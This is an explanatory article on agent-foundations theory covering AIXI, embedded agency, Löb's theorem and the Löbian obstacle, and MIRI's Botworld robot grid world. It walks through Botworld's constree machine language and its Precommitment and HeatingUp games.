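# Self-modifying agents in toy worlds: Botworld and other models of agents that reason about their successors

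## Agents inside their own world, and what logic lets them prove about themselves

A self-modifying agent is a program that chooses actions, some of which change the program or memory that will determine its later actions. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI theory concerned with what an agent is and what it means for one to reason well, study such agents mostly in toy worlds, which are invented settings with rules short enough to write down in full. For example, a robot that sorts parcels might store its program in its own memory and be able to overwrite it with another. If someone offers it a new program that runs faster and has sorted every test parcel correctly so far, the robot has to decide whether to install it.

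After the swap, the new program decides everything, including whether to swap back. Researchers call the program that acts in the agent's place after a choice its successor. It is convenient to count an unchanged copy as a successor too, because a robot that turns the offer down still leaves tomorrow's decisions to some program and needs a reason to trust it. Tests give some reason, but they cover only the parcels someone thought to test. A proof could cover all of them, which is why so many of the models below have agents that look for proofs.

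### The agent outside the world

The usual theory of ideal agents has no obvious place for the robot's question. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out that theory. In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. A policy assigns an action to each history of such exchanges, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible by some final cycle $m$. Hutter models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions to the environment, and another carries observations and rewards back to the agent. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, and the agent does all its thinking on its own work tape.

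If the agent knows the environment, finding the best policy is just a (possibly enormous) calculation. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for the case where it doesn't. AIXI plans over every computable environment at once:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a possible program for the environment, run on a universal computer $U$. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the history, and a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at each step, working back from the last cycle to the present one.

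Hutter calls AIXI universally optimal, but presents this as an expectation. The proven result is only that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. AIXI is also uncomputable. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

AIXI*tl* is the version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of length up to $l$ that compute for at most time $t$ per cycle, and it also limits the length of proofs. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. Before the first cycle, AIXI*tl* checks every possible proof up to the length limit and keeps the programs whose estimates it can prove never exceed the reward that AIXI's weighting of environments would predict for them. In every cycle, it runs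 all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of this kind. The qualifier matters because the comparison is between the programs' claims. A program gets no credit for acting brilliantly if it cannot justify a high claim, and it is excluded entirely if its claims are honest but cannot be proved so. The computation per cycle grows as $t\cdot 2^l$, and even a length limit of 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ programs.

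AIXI*tl* requires a proof about a program before letting it act, which is close to what the parcel robot needs. But the procedure that vets the programs is never a candidate for replacement. It also takes far longer than $t$ per cycle, so it isn't among the programs it vets.

### When the program is part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. AIXI is like a person playing a video game, who interacts with the game only through the screen and the buttons. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, name this player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent. Emmy's program runs inside the world she acts on, so the world can read, damage or change it. She has no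 clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it, and can reason about and improve herself.

The most obvious loss is that an agent of the AIXI type cannot understand physical effects on itself, such as heat causing errors in its memory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the work on this subject, gives this example in its announcement of Botworld, a grid world of robots whose programs can be read and rewritten. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that an environment can also spy on and manipulate an agent inside it.

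An agent can learn about damage from the effect on its reward, and Hutter expects a robot that receives less reward when it malfunctions to look after itself. But he notes that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with no time to learn from the experience.

Self-modification makes the problem worse. In AIXI's formula, every later action is also chosen by taking a maximum, which assumes that AIXI will keep choosing actions until cycle $m$. That assumption is in doubt for the parcel robot, since the candidate may replace the agent before then. One could model the swap as part of the environment, using a program $q$ in which the agent's outputs have no effect after the swap and the candidate moves the robot's arms instead. This works for a computable candidate but not for a successor as capable as AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and no $q$ can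 contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same observation about worlds with several agents. If the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among those AIXI considers, and any analysis that assumes it is does not apply.

That assumption, called realizability, is that the agent's initial beliefs give the true environment a nonzero probability. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that all the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions need it. An embedded agent cannot meet it in the ordinary way, because a complete model of its world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent.

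Some proposed repairs use reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device, and that answer at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. These oracles make it possible to define a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but they list one serious limitation. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. A faster program, for example, would not benefit it. Orseau and Ring went further and treated the agent as only a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence.

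### What a theory can prove about itself

A robot with limited computing power cannot simulate every future in which its successor might act, but it can reason about the successor's program. To do this it needs a theory, which is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

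The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. That sounds like an odd choice for a robot with parcels to sort, but number codes can stand for sentences, proofs and programs. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is an arithmetical formula that holds exactly when the number $n$ codes a proof of the sentence $A$ in the theory $T$. "Some number codes a proof of $A$ in $T$" is then itself a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians write it $\Box_T A$, or just $\Box A$, and read it as "$A$ is provable in $T$". For theories like Peano arithmetic the box obeys three rules, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states as follows:

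- If $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$.
- $T$ proves $\Box(A\to B)\to(\Box A\to\Box B)$.
- $T$ proves $\Box A\to\Box\Box A$.

To justify relying on its proofs, a robot might use a self-trust axiom, the assumption that whatever a given theory $T$ proves is true. Logicians call this a reflection principle and write it as $\Box_T A\to A$ for every sentence $A$. A person who believes that $T$ is sound believes every one of these sentences, but whether $T$ itself can prove them is a separate question.

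Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic "cannot prove that the system itself is consistent". The theorem also shows that a consistent theory can include a false statement. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction", so adding that statement as an axiom produces a larger theory that is also consistent. A robot that reasoned in this larger theory would never contradict itself, but it would believe the new axiom, which is false.

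Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 goes much further. It answered a question from Leon Henkin, who had asked about sentences that assert their own provability (Gödel's famous sentence asserts its own unprovability). **Löb's theorem: if $T$ proves $\Box A\to A$, then $T$ already proves $A$.**

The proof is short. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box A\to A$.

1. The diagonal lemma, a standard device for building self-referential sentences, gives a sentence $S$ for which $T$ proves $S\leftrightarrow(\Box S\to A)$.
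2. If $S$ is provable, then so is $\Box S\to A$, by step 1. But if $S$ is provable, $\Box S$ is provable too, by the third rule. Put the two together and $A$ is provable. All this reasoning fits inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box S\to\Box A$.
3. By the supposition, $T$ proves $\Box A\to A$. Chained to step 2, this gives $\Box S\to A$.
4. That is the right-hand side of step 1, so $T$ proves $S$.
5. Since $T$ proves $S$, it proves $\Box S$ by the first rule. With step 3, it proves $A$.

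The textbook compares this to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's argument has the same structure but replaces "true" with "provable", which makes it a valid proof of a theorem instead of a paradox.

Let $A$ be "0 = 1", and suppose $T$ proves its own consistency, that is, $\neg\Box(0=1)$. Then $T$ also proves $\Box(0=1)\to 0=1$, because an implication holds whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $0=1$, so $T$ is inconsistent. A consistent $T$ therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's result.

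Gödel's theorem blocks one instance of self-trust, and Löb's theorem blocks all the others except those where $T$ already proves $A$, which are useless to the robot. Adding the missing sentences as axioms doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that the instance $\Box\bot\to\bot$ (where $\bot$ stands for a contradiction) clashes with Löb's principle. One can safely add "whatever $T$ proves is true" to a sound $T$, but the result is a stronger theory that still cannot prove that whatever it proves is true.

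A theory's proof of its own consistency is poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. But the robot needs such a proof to trust its successor. Suppose the successor will act only when it has a proof in $T$ that the act is safe. The robot can check this by reading the successor's program. To conclude that the successor's acts will be safe, the robot must also infer that what is provable in $T$ is true, and if the robot itself reasons in $T$, Löb's theorem rules out that inference. The literature calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

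### What a toy model can establish

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that has no successor. In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", with $x$ larger than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. This rule seems safe because it seems that no such proof could exist.

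Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose $P$ is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds a proof and takes the 5. It gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the theory can prove this implication from the agent's source code. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is therefore provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

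Here, a program of a dozen lines refutes the plausible belief that an agent which acts on valid proofs and searches long enough will pick the better of two options. Toy models are good for this because one fully specified counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, even if nobody would build the agent in question. Toy worlds can also be used to prove that something is impossible. Hutter describes two environments in which one first action leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent zero, with the actions' roles swapped between the environments. Whatever an agent does first, it gets no reward in one of them, so no agent can be close to the best in every environment. Other constructions show that something is possible. Reflective oracles showed that an agent like AIXI can belong to the same class of machines as the environments it reasons about, which was far from obvious.

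MIRI defends this style of work with an imagined argument in which a programmer objects that an abstract model would never run on a real computer, and a theorist replies that it isn't meant to. The theorist has a good case as long as the claim is about what can or cannot happen.

Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as data to predict, just like its observations. They placed it in a very simple world that copies the agent's last action back to it, and proved that for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never settle on the right answer. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent choosing its own would ever produce such a sequence. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they sum to one removes the failure, at least in deterministic worlds.

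## Botworld: a grid world of robots with readable and rewritable programs

Botworld is a specific world in which one can write down a single agent and work out exactly what happens to it, whereas Löb's theorem and the failures of AIXI concern agents in general. Its laws fill a few hundred lines of code. MIRI (2014) announced it on 10 April as a technical report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The report is a "literate" Haskell program, which means that one file contains both the code and a prose explanation. The next day, Soares (2014) published the code alone in *Illiterate Botworld*.

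### Squares, robots and seven commands

Botworld is a deterministic cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all change at once in discrete steps, each according to its own contents and those of its neighbours. In the best-known cellular automaton, Conway's Game of Life, a cell is either on or off. A Botworld cell is either a wall, which nothing can enter, or a square that can hold any number of robots and items. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and the grid wraps round, so a robot that walks off the right-hand edge reappears on the left.

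A robot consists of a frame, a processor, some registers and an inventory. The frame has a colour and a strength, and the processor has a speed. The registers are the robot's memory, and each one holds data up to a fixed size. The inventory is whatever the robot is carrying. Frames, processors and registers also exist as loose items, along with shields and cargo. Cargo does nothing, but a game can give it a value. A frame weighs 100 units, while a processor, a register or a shield weighs 1, and the total weight a robot carries cannot exceed its frame's strength.

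In each step a robot gives one of seven commands:

- Move to a neighbouring square.
- Lift an item that lies in the square.
- Drop an item from the inventory.
- Inspect a robot in the same square, which means reading its processor and memory.
- Destroy a robot in the same square, which breaks it into parts.
- Build a new robot from parts that lie in the square, and choose the contents of its memory.
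- Pass, which does nothing.

All the robots in a square act at the same moment, so the rules have to settle conflicts. If two robots try to take the same item, whether to lift it or to build with it, neither gets it. Only valid attempts count, so a robot cannot block another by trying to lift something too heavy for it or by trying to build from the wrong parts. A valid build needs exactly one frame, exactly one processor and any number of registers. The same check stops a robot from getting two registers by listing one twice.

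Inspecting and destroying both count as attacks. A robot that moves to another square in the same step escapes them. A robot that stays blocks every attack if it has at least as many shields as there are attacks, and blocks none if it has fewer. Each attack uses up one shield either way. Two robots attacking together can therefore destroy a third that has one shield, although either alone would have failed in that step.

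A destroyed robot leaves its parts and inventory on the ground, with the registers emptied. But its last command still works, because all commands in a step take effect simultaneously. So two robots can destroy each other, and a robot can build a child in the same step that an enemy destroys it.

Each player in a game has a home square, and the score is the total value of the items carried by robots in that square at the end, no matter who built the robots. Items on the ground there don't count. Soares and Fallenstein chose this rule because a player is not tied to a single robot. A good program may start in one robot and end up in twenty, or only in robots built during the game, so it would make little sense to score the survival of the original.

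### The machine inside a robot

Each register holds a binary tree, which is either empty (the code calls this Nil) or a pair of smaller trees. These trees can encode anything a robot needs. A list is a pair of its first element and the rest of the list. A whole number is a list of binary digits, and an instruction is a number paired with its arguments. The size of a tree is the number of pairs in it.

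Three of the registers have fixed jobs. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 the input and register 2 the output. The robot can use any others as it likes. A step then goes as follows:

1. Every robot's command, taken from register 2, takes effect, and register 2 becomes empty.
2. A description of what has just happened in the square goes into register 1.
3. The machine runs the program in register 0, for at most as many instructions as the processor's speed allows.

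A robot thus always acts on what it computed in the previous step. For the first step, the player has to put a command into register 2 by hand.

Soares and Fallenstein call the machine language constree. It has four instructions, and the numbers after each one name registers:

- `Nilify a` empties register a.
- `Construct a b c` joins the trees in a and b into a pair and puts it in c.
- `Deconstruct a b c` splits the pair in a and puts its halves in b and c.
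- `CopyIfNil a b c` copies b into c if a is empty, and otherwise does nothing.

The instruction set has no arithmetic or jump instructions. To loop or branch, a program has to write new instructions into register 0, and `CopyIfNil` is the only conditional instruction.

A robot's program makes an error if it contains something that isn't an instruction, names a register that doesn't exist, splits an empty tree or writes a tree too big for its register. Any of these errors clears all of the robot's registers. The robot keeps its body and inventory, but with an empty program it never acts again. This can easily happen when a program inspects another robot and assumes that the inspection worked. If the target had a shield or left the square, the input holds an empty tree in place of the target's memory, and trying to split that tree clears the inspecting robot's registers.

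### A robot that has to copy itself back

The machine deletes each instruction from register 0 just before carrying it out, and stops when the register is empty. Running a program therefore erases it, and the robot will have no program in the next step unless the program puts itself back.

Suppose a robot has six registers, numbered 0 to 5. Register 3 is empty, register 5 holds the command "move east", and registers 0 and 4 both hold this program:

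```
CopyIfNil 3 5 2
CopyIfNil 3 4 0
```

Since register 3 is empty, both copies always go through, and the program amounts to "copy 5 to 2, copy 4 to 0". At speed 2, a run in Soares's code goes like this:

| | Register 0 (program) | Register 2 (output) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | copy 5 to 2, copy 4 to 0 | empty |
| After one instruction | copy 4 to 0 | move east |
| After two instructions | copy 5 to 2, copy 4 to 0 | move east |

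Register 0 is empty at the start of the second instruction. The copy from register 4 then fills it, so the robot ends the run with its original program and a command ready to execute. It moves east forever, or until it meets a wall, which it then keeps pushing against. A faster processor makes no difference, because any two consecutive instructions include the one that writes the command. At speed 1, the robot runs only half of its program per step, so it moves every other step.

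Without the second instruction, the first run puts "move east" into register 2 and leaves register 0 empty, so the robot takes one step east and then stands still for the rest of the game. The machine has made no error and erased nothing. The command is still in register 5, and register 4 still holds the full program if it did before, but no instruction is left to copy either of them. The original robot would stop even sooner if register 3 held something, because both copy instructions would then do nothing.

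The last variation leaves register 0 alone and changes register 4. It adds a register 6 with the command "move west" and sets register 4 to "copy 6 to 2, copy 4 to 0". The old program runs once more, which moves the robot one more step east but also installs the new program, and from then on the robot walks west. If register 4 instead holds a tree that isn't a program, the robot at speed 2 still takes its last step east before the next run wipes its memory. At speed 3 it doesn't take that step, because the machine reaches the invalid tree in the same run and wipes the output with the rest of memory.

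In an ordinary computer, a program stays the same until something changes it. This robot uses the same instruction to stay the same or to become something else, and only the contents of register 4 determine which happens. An unchanged copy can therefore accurately be called a successor. This is weak support for broader conclusions, though, because it follows from the machine language, which Soares and Fallenstein regarded as replaceable.

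### Two ways to make a successor

A robot can put a new program into its own register 0, as above, or it can build another robot. Rewriting is quick and needs no materials, but a robot has no command for giving itself a faster processor or an extra register. A robot that finds a better processor can benefit from it only by building a successor around it and copying its own program into that successor.

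A robot can build another only from parts lying on the ground, so it must first drop any it has collected, one per step. The build command must include the child's whole starting memory and fit in the builder's output register. If it doesn't fit, trying to write it causes an error, and the builder loses its memory before it has built anything. If the command fits but one of the child's registers is too small for its contents, that register starts out empty, without any warning. If this is register 0, the child never acts. If all goes well, the child's machine first runs at the end of the step in which it was built, and the builder carries on alongside it.

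A robot cannot write into the program of an intact robot. But it can achieve nearly the same effect by inspecting the other robot in one step, destroying it in the next, and then rebuilding it from the parts with its old memory changed in one place.

In all these cases, the robot that makes the successor can know the successor's program completely, since it chose every register. Like the parcel robot, it still has to draw a conclusion from that program, and the Löbian obstacle arises at that step.

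### What other robots can see

A robot sees only its own square, and its input doesn't include its position on the grid. It sees the frame, inventory and action of every robot that was there in the last step, including those that have just arrived, left or died. It can't see their processors or registers. When a robot builds another, onlookers learn which parts it used but not what program it installed. They also can't tell a robot that passes from one that gave a meaningless command.

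An inspection reveals the target's speed and the size and contents of every register. The result comes at the end of the input, so it is the first part lost if the inspector's input register is too small. It shows the target's memory from before its latest run, and the target may have rewritten itself during that run. But the inspector also has most of the target's input for that run, because both were in the same square. With a fast enough processor, it could simulate the run and find out the target's next command before it takes effect.

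This creates problems that the usual theory of agents leaves out. MIRI mentions Newcomb-like problems, in which someone predicts what an agent will do and acts on the prediction. In a simpler case from Soares and Fallenstein, a robot looks for an action it can prove will earn at least some amount $u$. The usual framework assumes that an agent affects the world only through its actions. Under that assumption, if the robot can prove that some other program would have earned at least $u$ in its place, it will earn at least $u$ too, because it can do what that program would have done. This guarantee fails when the robot shares a square with a second robot that reads its registers and pays out only if it finds the program "do nothing ever". Even if the first robot does nothing at every step, it gets no money, because its registers hold a different program.

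In Botworld, the agent's program is part of the world, but much of the old separation between mind and world remains. Registers aren't made of anything smaller. Running a program has no side effects on the square, such as heat. Nothing outside a living robot can change its memory, apart from the input that arrives in register 1 and the command that leaves register 2. The heat damage in MIRI's example was part of the argument for building Botworld, but it could not happen there.

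Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that Botworld has a boundary between agent and environment, but they describe it as breakable. They argue that real computers also run undisturbed most of the time, and that a capable machine would use that fact while guarding against the exceptions. In Botworld the exceptions are that other robots may destroy an agent or read its program. They also tried to design Botworld so that it could in principle be built inside a simpler automaton such as the Game of Life, where a robot would be a pattern of cells like everything else. They hoped that an analysis of an agent in Botworld would carry over to that setting. This hope is reasonable for problems about being read or destroyed, but it is harder to see how it would hold for gradual damage to an agent's memory, which Botworld's rules exclude.

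### What Botworld was for

MIRI presented Botworld mainly as a source of concrete examples. When someone claims that a certain kind of agent runs into a problem, a Botworld game can contain that problem, and when someone proposes a better design, others can look for cases in which it fails. Many readers took Botworld for a programming game and asked Soares what they were supposed to do with it. In his reply, *Exploring Botworld*, he blamed the confusion on his own failure to explain. He and Fallenstein wanted a tool for comparing theories of agents, and expected to write mostly about complicated agents in simple games. Readers were welcome to play with it, but they needed only a rough idea of the rules to follow the research.

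In reply, version 1.1 made Botworld easier to work with without changing the laws of its world. The new code splits each step into an environment phase, in which the commands take effect, and a computation phase, in which the machines run, so that users can stop between the two and inspect the state. It also simplifies the input format, so existing programs that read their input had to be changed. A small language called ct lets programmers refer to registers by name. In ct, the walking robot's program is `WRITE` followed by the name of the register that holds the command, and `EXEC` followed by the name of the register that holds the program. Both shortcuts compile to `CopyIfNil`, so they work only if the robot has an empty register called NIL.

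There were also four new games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both do worse than if they had cooperated. Each of two robots starts in its player's home square with an item worth \$1 to its own player and \$2 to the other, and the game lasts one step. Each player gets \$2 if both robots cross to the other's home square and \$1 if both stay. If only one crosses, both items end up in the home square of the player whose robot stayed, and that player gets \$3 while the other gets nothing. A player therefore gets \$1 more by staying, whatever the opponent does.

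Another game is a Stag Hunt, which uses the rule about shields. Two hare robots each carry one low-value item and have no shields. A stag robot carries two valuable items and has one shield. Each of the two hunters has just enough time to attack once, take one item and get home. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but both hunters must attack the stag in the same step to bring it down. The remaining games are about self-destruction and about precommitment, in which a robot has to rewrite itself to win.

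### Core War, Tierra and the missing theorem prover

Several readers of the announcement thought of *Core War*, a 1984 programming game in which two programs share one memory and each tries to stop the other by overwriting the instructions it is about to run. These programs are even more exposed than Botworld's robots, whose registers enemies cannot write to. But one reader pointed out that a short loop in *Core War* can quickly alter a large part of the world, so studying an opponent's code carefully is pointless. Botworld gives more reason to study it, because a robot gets only one command per step, however fast it is, and may run thousands of instructions to choose that command.

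Another reader complained that someone reinvents Tierra every ten years or so. Tierra is a simulation from the early 1990s by the ecologist Thomas Ray, in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processor time. Botworld resembles Tierra only loosely, because it has no mutation. A robot's descendants differ from it only if some program makes them different, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted to study that deliberate choice.

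A later post, *Creating a Proper Space to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, calls Botworld "useful but pretty complex" and compares it with two alternatives. Core War has the advantage that all its computation takes place inside the world. The Game of Life has much simpler rules and can in principle contain any program, but writing out a decision problem in it by hand would take far too long. Botworld avoids that work by making robots, shields and registers part of its laws of nature, but this also keeps much of the boundary between agent and world.

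In the most serious objection, one reader doubted that a Botworld robot would ever gain anything substantial by analysing other programs or designing successors, because technical reasons ruled out robots that prove theorems or make complex plans. Botworld's rules allow such robots, since they set no practical limit on a processor's speed or a register's size. But someone would have to write a theorem prover using only four instructions on binary trees, and running it could take a long time.

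The reply to this was a passage from the technical report, where Soares and Fallenstein had written that they might replace constree with something more convenient when they modelled particular decision problems. Many robots would need to reason about Botworld's laws, which are hard to express in constree. Soares and Fallenstein thus conceded the practical point, but they also gave up part of what made Botworld attractive. MIRI had advertised a world in which one could program actual agents and run them, whereas with a theorem-proving robot, one would have to argue on paper about what its program would do.

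The same limit applied to decision theories. In the discussion of *Exploring Botworld*, a reader asked whether robots that follow rival theories could play each other to see which scores higher. The answer was that nobody knew how to program such a theory in general. One could work out the theory's recommendation for a single game and program a robot to follow it, but a game simple enough for this is probably simple enough to solve without running it. Another reader joked that the next version would accept robots written in Coq, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). A later version of Botworld was written inside a different proof assistant.

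## The Precommitment game: when an agent must rewrite itself to win

The Precommitment game, which came with version 1.1 of Botworld, is small enough to follow on paper, even when one of the players is a program too large for anyone to write. Soares used it in 2014 to argue that AIXI*tl*, the time- and length-bounded version of AIXI, is no longer the best bounded agent once it runs inside the world it acts on. A robot in this game can earn a large payment only by temporarily giving a simpler program control of its body, which AIXI*tl* cannot do.

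### Two squares and five steps

The world has a left square and a right square, and the game lasts five steps. The player programs a robot called Rob, which starts in the left square with cargo worth \$1. The left square is the player's home, so the score is the value of whatever robots are carrying there after the fifth step. A second robot, Omega, starts in the right square with cargo worth \$100 and enough shields that Rob can't destroy it in time. Omega runs a fixed program with four states, which Rob can inspect.

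If Rob stays at home, the player gets \$1. Omega will swap its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob first shows that it is certain to go through with the swap. A successful trade goes like this:

| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves right | waits |
| 2 | waits | inspects Rob |
| 3 | drops the \$1 cargo | drops the \$100 cargo |
| 4 | lifts the \$100 cargo | lifts the \$1 cargo |
| 5 | moves left | stays |

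Omega has to drop the cargo in step 3 because Rob needs step 4 to lift it and step 5 to get home. A Botworld robot computes each command at the end of the previous step, so Omega must decide at the end of step 2, before it can see whether Rob drops anything, and can base its decision only on the inspection.

### What Omega looks for

Omega can't simulate Rob, whose machine may hold something as large as AIXI*tl*. It compares Rob's first eight registers with a fixed pattern instead.

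The pattern relies on a wait loop. Botworld empties a robot's output register once per step, just before the robot's machine runs. A program that has written its next command can therefore loop until it finds the register empty, which means a new step has begun. Without a wait loop or something similar, a program on a fast processor could overwrite its command before the robot had carried it out.

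Registers 0, 1 and 2 hold the program, the input and the output. Omega's requirements for the next five are below, with one way of writing each program in Botworld's machine language:

| Register | Contents | As code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | `Nil` |
| 4 | the command to drop the first item carried | `Drop 0` |
| 5 | a wait loop that leads to register 6 | `CopyIfNil 2 6 0`, `CopyIfNil 3 5 0` |
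| 6 | a program that issues the drop command, then runs register 7 | `CopyIfNil 3 4 2`, `CopyIfNil 3 7 0` |
| 7 | a wait loop that leads to any register r | `CopyIfNil 2 r 0`, `CopyIfNil 3 7 0` |

The first instruction in register 5 loads register 6 as the new program if the output register is empty. Otherwise it does nothing, and the second instruction reloads the loop. The second instruction always works because register 3 is empty, which is presumably why Omega requires this.

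Suppose Rob's program register is in the loop from register 5 when Omega inspects it. Omega can't see Rob's next run, because an inspection is always one run out of date, but on a processor as fast as Rob's, the loop determines what that run will do. The machine will find the output register empty, leave the loop, write the drop command and then loop in register 7 until the following step. No other program gets a turn before Rob has dropped its cargo.

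Omega's check produces false negatives but no false positives. It rejects many other programs that would drop the cargo in step 3, including one that kept the same instructions in registers 10 to 14. Omega loses a trade each time this happens. With a false positive, a robot would pass the check and then keep its cargo, and Omega could lose its \$100 cargo for nothing. The strict pattern prevents this, and it works without Omega having to understand the robot it is dealing with.

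### A few instructions that win

Winning takes no intelligence, since a short program in the code released with *Exploring Botworld* does it. The player puts "move right" into Rob's output register by hand, so Rob has already moved right when his machine first runs. That run has to leave the machine in the first wait loop with its registers set correctly. The drop command then follows automatically, and the instructions in register r make Rob lift the \$100 cargo and go home. The released code plays the game twice and keeps Rob's memory between games, so the program also has to restore its starting arrangement.

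Register r can lead to any program. A very large and clever program could store itself in the higher registers, let the pattern run the machine long enough to satisfy Omega, and then take over again with nothing lost. The game therefore requires only mild, temporary self-modification, but during that short time Rob's machine must actually run a program that can do nothing except drop the cargo.

### Why AIXItl never gets the money

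A learning agent can't be expected to win a game it has never seen, so Soares lets AIXI*tl* play repeatedly, with Rob's registers preserved between games. He imagines a very large AIXI*tl* written in Botworld's machine language inside Rob, using Rob's input and output registers as its input and output channels. If Rob ends a game in the left square, AIXI*tl* receives the value of everything that robots are carrying there as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing.

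AIXI*tl* can now choose among Botworld's commands, but none of them writes to Rob's own registers. Whatever AIXI*tl* chooses, Omega finds it in the registers instead of the pattern and keeps its cargo, so AIXI*tl* never earns more than \$1 per game. More training and larger limits on time and length don't help, and AIXI*tl* can't get the reward even by accident. According to Soares, the full AIXI would fail in the same way in an imaginary version of Botworld that could run it.

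This will happen even if AIXI's learning works perfectly. If AIXI comes to expect that no sequence of commands will ever bring it more than \$1, it is right, and keeping the dollar is then the best it can do, even though it ends up with \$99 less than a program of a few instructions.

Hutter had described AIXI*tl* as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. This is false for programs running in Rob's registers, because the short program fits easily within the limits and earns \$100. Hutter's theorem still holds, because it concerns policies and assumes, as the usual framework does, that an agent affects the world only through its actions. If AIXI*tl* issued exactly the same commands as the short program (right, wait, drop, lift, left), it would return home with nothing, because Omega would not have dropped the \$100 cargo. Two programs with the same policy would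 thus earn different amounts, which that assumption rules out.

Soares also grants that an AIXI*tl* that ran outside Botworld and wrote Rob's starting program as its action could write one that wins. AIXI*tl* fails only when it is itself the program in Rob's registers.

AIXI's optimality results are weaker than they sound. Hutter proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that every policy meets this standard. It also shows that an unlucky choice of the universal computer in AIXI's formula can make AIXI malfunction seriously, because it doesn't explore enough to overcome its initial bias. The Precommitment game therefore undermined the view of AIXI*tl* as an ideal agent more than it undermined any theorem about it.

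### Heat instead of source code

Few real trading partners will read an agent's memory and insist on a particular layout. Soares accepted that this made the game look unrealistic, and offered a second one, HeatingUp, in which nobody reads any code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with Rob's first:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
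|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

To exploit, Rob must first do a heavy computation, which heats up its hardware. Omega can measure the temperature and defects exactly when Rob heats up. A sensible Rob that knows this will avoid heavy computation, cooperate and get 2. But AIXI*tl* runs through an enormous number of programs before every action, even cooperating, so it is always hot and always gets 1.

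*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a harsher version without a second player. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one honestly for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking the box requires a very long computation. The box destroys all the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, so an agent that is too hot gets 0 whatever it does.

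He is criticizing Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. The measure treats an agent as a function from observations to actions. A program that finds an action at once therefore gets the same score as one that finds the same action after an exhaustive search, although only the second would set off the thermometer. The measure has no way to represent heat, so it cannot represent the game.

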